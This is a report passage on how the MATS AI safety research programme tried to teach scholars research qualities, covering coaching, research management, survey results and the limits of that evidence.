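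The interviewees reported that senior engineers got far more out of AI coding tools than junior ones, who often accepted badly designed code without noticing. They expected demand for junior people who mainly carry out technical tasks to fall within two to five years. That forecast already looks cautious, since AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories by late 2026. Most of the technical organisations also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experiments.

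An AI agent could now rewrite the examples and retrain the probe for Ruth, the hypothetical scholar who spent a week on both. It might also suggest that the probe had learned to measure answer length. Ruth would still need to know enough to check that suggestion and decide whether a better probe was worth having.

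## Teaching these qualities: what was proposed, tried and measured

Wasil hoped readers would treat the mentors' list as skills to work on, and would not conclude that anyone who lacked them could never be a good researcher. He thought many of the qualities were highly malleable and all of them at least somewhat so. Many great researchers, he added, are weak in one or two. He suggested that general training might help people learn:

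- what to do when they are stuck on a problem
- how to use their network to find solutions
- when and how to ask for help
- how to stay motivated when they are lost
- how to lead meetings with their mentors
- how to look after their mental health

The mentors told Wasil what good scholars did, but that is not evidence that anyone can teach it. The commenter who read so many papers did offer some evidence of change. They estimated that a year earlier they had been about two standard deviations less relentless and motivated in research, and about one less resourceful. A rise of two standard deviations would take someone from roughly the 16th percentile to the 84th. The commenter did not say what caused the change, and a better project or a new job can make someone more persistent without any training.

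### Does a PhD already teach them?

One reader, who was not doing a PhD in AI, had the impression that these qualities were among the main things such a degree teaches. Another doubted that a PhD was the most efficient way to learn them but liked having a blueprint to follow.

Bowman mostly agreed, but called the picture messy. He wrote that PhD programmes nudge students towards these skills, and that people with PhDs are much stronger than average at most of them, but he thought a degree did not guarantee them. He added that a PhD is notoriously hard on mental health, even in a supportive lab, and often "teaches" people to stay motivated by putting them in stressful, confusing situations and giving them the degree if they cope.

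A former PhD student reported learning all six skills only in the few months after leaving the program, though much of that learning drew on experiences during the PhD. Someone who had never done a PhD doubted that ordinary teaching could convey such skills at all and expected people to work most of them out alone.

Bowman's comparison does not show that the degree made people stronger, since students who cannot stay motivated are more likely to drop out. The former student's account suggests that people need both to get stuck and to have a chance to think about how they handled it. If so, a coach who talks to researchers during a project may help more than a course beforehand.

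### Scholar Support, and why scholars hide problems

MATS was already trying this when Wasil published. The winter 2022–23 cohort had a support team, workshops on technical writing and research strategy, regular networking events and a community manager. Rocket, Gil and colleagues based their case for one-to-one coaching, called Scholar Support, on what staff had observed in earlier cohorts and what scholars had told them.

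Mentors needed their limited meeting time for technical questions, and they were not necessarily good at career or productivity coaching. Scholars also had a reason to hide problems from mentors, who helped decide who could stay for the four-month extension and might advise outside funders. The coaches therefore did not share what scholars told them with anyone who evaluated scholars, including mentors.

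This suggests another explanation for the scholars who wasted time instead of asking for help. Some may have known how to ask but thought it unwise to tell an evaluator that a week's code did not run. Others may have thought asking was pointless. In summer 2023, 55% of the surveyed scholars who had used Scholar Support said their mentor would probably or definitely not give them more time if they asked.

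Fear of a bad evaluation cannot fully explain scholars' reluctance to ask for help, because they could also have asked their peers, who had no say in evaluations. But a workshop on asking for help does little for someone who thinks asking is risky, whereas a confidential coach can help immediately.

Five coaches served the summer 2023 cohort, and 49 of the 60 scholars met one at least once. Ten scholars used half of the 160 coaching hours, about eight each, while the other 39 averaged about two. Among the 28 who gave written feedback, the most common benefits were career advice (28%) and help deciding what to do first (25%). Only two (7%) mentioned better communication with mentors and peers. Much of the coaching evidently met needs that the 2022 mentors had not raised.

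### Research Management

Keeping coaches and mentors apart meant that mentors did not hear about problems they could have solved, and coaches did not always know what mentors wanted. In autumn 2023 MATS tried another arrangement with the mentor Ethan Perez. A staff member met each of his scholars every week to ask about the project's progress, its main bottlenecks, the computing power they were using and needed, and any feedback for Perez, then condensed the answers into a weekly report. Rocket and colleagues quote Perez saying the notes added "almost all of the value" of his individual check-ins.

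MATS adopted this model, called Research Management, for most of the next cohort. Scholars no longer had to decide whether a problem was serious enough to mention, because somebody asked them about bottlenecks every week. The mentor also got a short summary, even if the scholar explained things badly. Both features work around the weaknesses that mentors had described in 2022, so scholars could benefit without getting better at asking or explaining.

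Some managers did teach. One scholar said theirs had taught them introspection techniques for getting unstuck. Another realised, while talking to their manager about what was slowing them down, that they were almost constantly short of sleep. *About my Job*, by someone who managed research at MATS in London in 2025, describes weekly meetings of about half an hour in which scholars prepare to see their mentor. They work out what they are unsure about and what help they need, which gives them practice at leading a meeting. The writer also had to work at challenging scholars' plans, since too much support and too little criticism early on can leave someone running uninformative experiments.

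The new arrangement partly gave up the confidentiality meant to make scholars candid. MATS planned to pass on summaries only with the scholar's consent, and the London manager removed anything sensitive from the notes. Mentors still learned things they had not heard directly. One switched from group meetings to individual ones after a manager passed on scholars' feedback. Another could address small problems and dissatisfaction at the next meeting, and thought they would otherwise have noticed them much later or not at all.

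Every fellow now works with the research management team, according to *Applying to MATS*. In its job advertisement *Research Manager* (2026), MATS offers $130,000 to $180,000 a year in Berkeley and asks for two to five years' experience in research, management or related work.

### What scholars said the support was worth

MATS asked scholars who had used Scholar Support how large a grant they would have wanted instead. The mean answer was $3,705 and the median was $750. One person answered $40,000 and confirmed that this was not a typo. If about 30 scholars answered, as they did for a similar question about productive hours, removing the $40,000 would cut the mean to about $2,450. That is still more than three times the median, so several other scholars must also have valued the coaching highly.

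The mean is more useful to a programme deciding whether the total benefit of coaching justifies the cost, but the median gives a new scholar a better idea of what to expect, because half of the users valued the coaching at $750 or less.

Answers about Research Management in winter 2023–24 were less lopsided, with a mean of $1,711 and a median of $1,000. The median scholar reported accomplishing 10% more because of it and gaining 10 productive hours. These two answers are hard to reconcile, because 10 hours is only 2.5% of ten 40-hour weeks. Managers may have steered scholars towards better tasks, which would raise what they accomplished without adding hours. Scholars may also have been guessing.

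The median mentor also reported accomplishing 10% more, gained four productive hours and valued the service at $3,000. Rocket and colleagues suggest that mentors may have put a higher price on it because their time was worth more.

The benefits of community health support were even more concentrated. The community manager helped with conflicts, gave emotional support and referred scholars to health services. In winter 2023–24 the median scholar reported gaining no productive hours from this, but the cohort reported 170 in total. The median reported improvement in well-being was 5%.

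This pattern is to be expected of a service for people in difficulty, since most scholars will not need it much in any ten-week period. Several who barely used it said they were glad it was there. But there is no agreed way to measure well-being as a percentage. In the previous cohort, one scholar reported a 1,000% improvement in mental health, and MATS left that response out of its graphs.

### Should training be compulsory?

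MATS has found that scholars dislike compulsory sessions. The winter 2022–23 cohort, which had to attend seminars, rated them lower than the next two cohorts, for whom they were optional. Required readings and discussion groups also did worse than optional ones. yams and colleagues concluded that scholars know best what they need, and that compulsory sessions take time from their research.

Part of the difference must come from who turns up. Suppose half of a cohort would rate a seminar 8 out of 10 and the other half would rate it 4. The average is 6 if everyone has to attend, but it rises to 8 if attendance is optional and only the first half comes, even though nobody has got more out of the seminar.

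Wasil proposed teaching scholars to use their network, but a scholar who rarely talks to the rest of the cohort is unlikely to volunteer for a workshop on it. In winter 2023–24, MATS enrolled everyone in seven weekly discussions of AI safety strategy unless they opted out. The median scholar attended four, and more than half would have preferred fewer, so MATS decided to make later groups opt-in. Yet one scholar said the random groups had led them to meet more of the cohort than they otherwise would have.

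Individual support seems to avoid much of the resentment. MATS provided Research Management by default, and scholars rated their likelihood of recommending it at 7.9 out of 10 on average, the same as for the voluntary Scholar Support that preceded it. A weekly conversation about a scholar's own project is easier to justify to them than a general seminar.

### Did the qualities themselves change?

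The winter 2023–24 scholars rated themselves on a ten-point scale at the start and end of the programme. On average, their ratings rose by 1.35 points for research taste and by 1.25 points for understanding AI risk and how their work would reduce it. The second measure is close to what the mentors Wasil interviewed called strong models of AI safety. The ratings did not cover perseverance, asking for help or communication.

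Even the improvements scholars reported do not show what the support achieved. Anyone who does research full-time for ten weeks will probably learn something without a coach. The scholars who met coaches most may have been having a difficult time, and many people recover from that without help. Scholars' standards can also shift as they meet better researchers, which Rocket and colleagues suggest is one reason some self-ratings fell. Extra productive hours during a programme also do not show whether a scholar will be more productive after the coaching ends.

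A fair test would coach a randomly chosen half of the scholars and compare how the two halves behaved, for example by recording how long they stayed stuck before contacting anyone. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of about 0.7 standard deviations with 60 scholars, or about 0.5 with today's 120. MATS could easily detect a change as large as the one Wasil's commenter reported, but it might miss a modest improvement that was still worthwhile.

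The extension gives a rough idea of how scholars fare with less supervision. MATS reviewed the one that ran from April to July 2024, using surveys and interviews with fewer than 20 of its 36 scholars at a time. Scholars found research managers more helpful than during the main programme, largely because mentors were less involved. Some had trouble with motivation and productivity, and some of the less experienced scholars were unsure how to use a manager. Scholars advised later participants to seek people out at the office, even if it meant "awkwardly walking up to them". Ten weeks in Berkeley evidently had not made every scholar self-sufficient, although those who struggled might have struggled much more without that time.

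Later data do not settle the question. MATS (2026) found that mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across the four cohorts before summer 2026. Mentors scored scholars on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single underlying factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in these scores. Mentors who thought well of a scholar tended to rate them highly on everything. MATS would therefore learn little from adding a score for perseverance unless mentors based it on specific things the scholar had done.

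Grades for scholars' written research plans are not a good substitute. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that the grades had correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 with mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts, and near zero with later publications.

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. Training could account for some of the rest, but so could a well-matched mentor, a lucky project or inconsistent rating. When MATS surveyed alumni in 2025, 32 credited the programme with improving their research or technical skill and 30 with strengthening their résumé, while 13 named one-to-one support from staff. Alumni chose whether to respond, and those with successful careers were probably more likely to do so.

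### How long it takes

By 2024 MATS staff were cautious about how much they could teach in ten weeks. Yams and colleagues wrote that it was more reliable to admit applicants who were "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a very fast learner from scratch. They meant research ability in general, which they thought usually takes years to develop. Wasil could still be right that the qualities are malleable, but if they take years to change, a short programme would have to select for them as well as teach them.

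People seem to learn some research skills faster than others. For *A model of research skill* (2024), L Rudolf L asked researchers what a bright, "agentic" technical person would probably fail at and be unable to fix quickly. Because the question was about someone already resourceful, the answers unsurprisingly differed from those of Wasil's mentors. The post lists three skills: research taste, communication, and "paranoia", meaning suspicion of one's own results. Many people apparently learn enough paranoia from a single round of peer review, while taste takes the longest.

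To show why taste matters, L Rudolf L imagines a proof that takes four steps. Someone with an 80% chance of choosing each step correctly will succeed in 41% of attempts, and someone with a 60% chance in 13%. Perseverance can make up some of the difference. If the attempts are independent, the second person has a 43% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries. L Rudolf L thinks taste comes from seeing many ideas succeed and fail, so the failed attempts may also improve their judgment.
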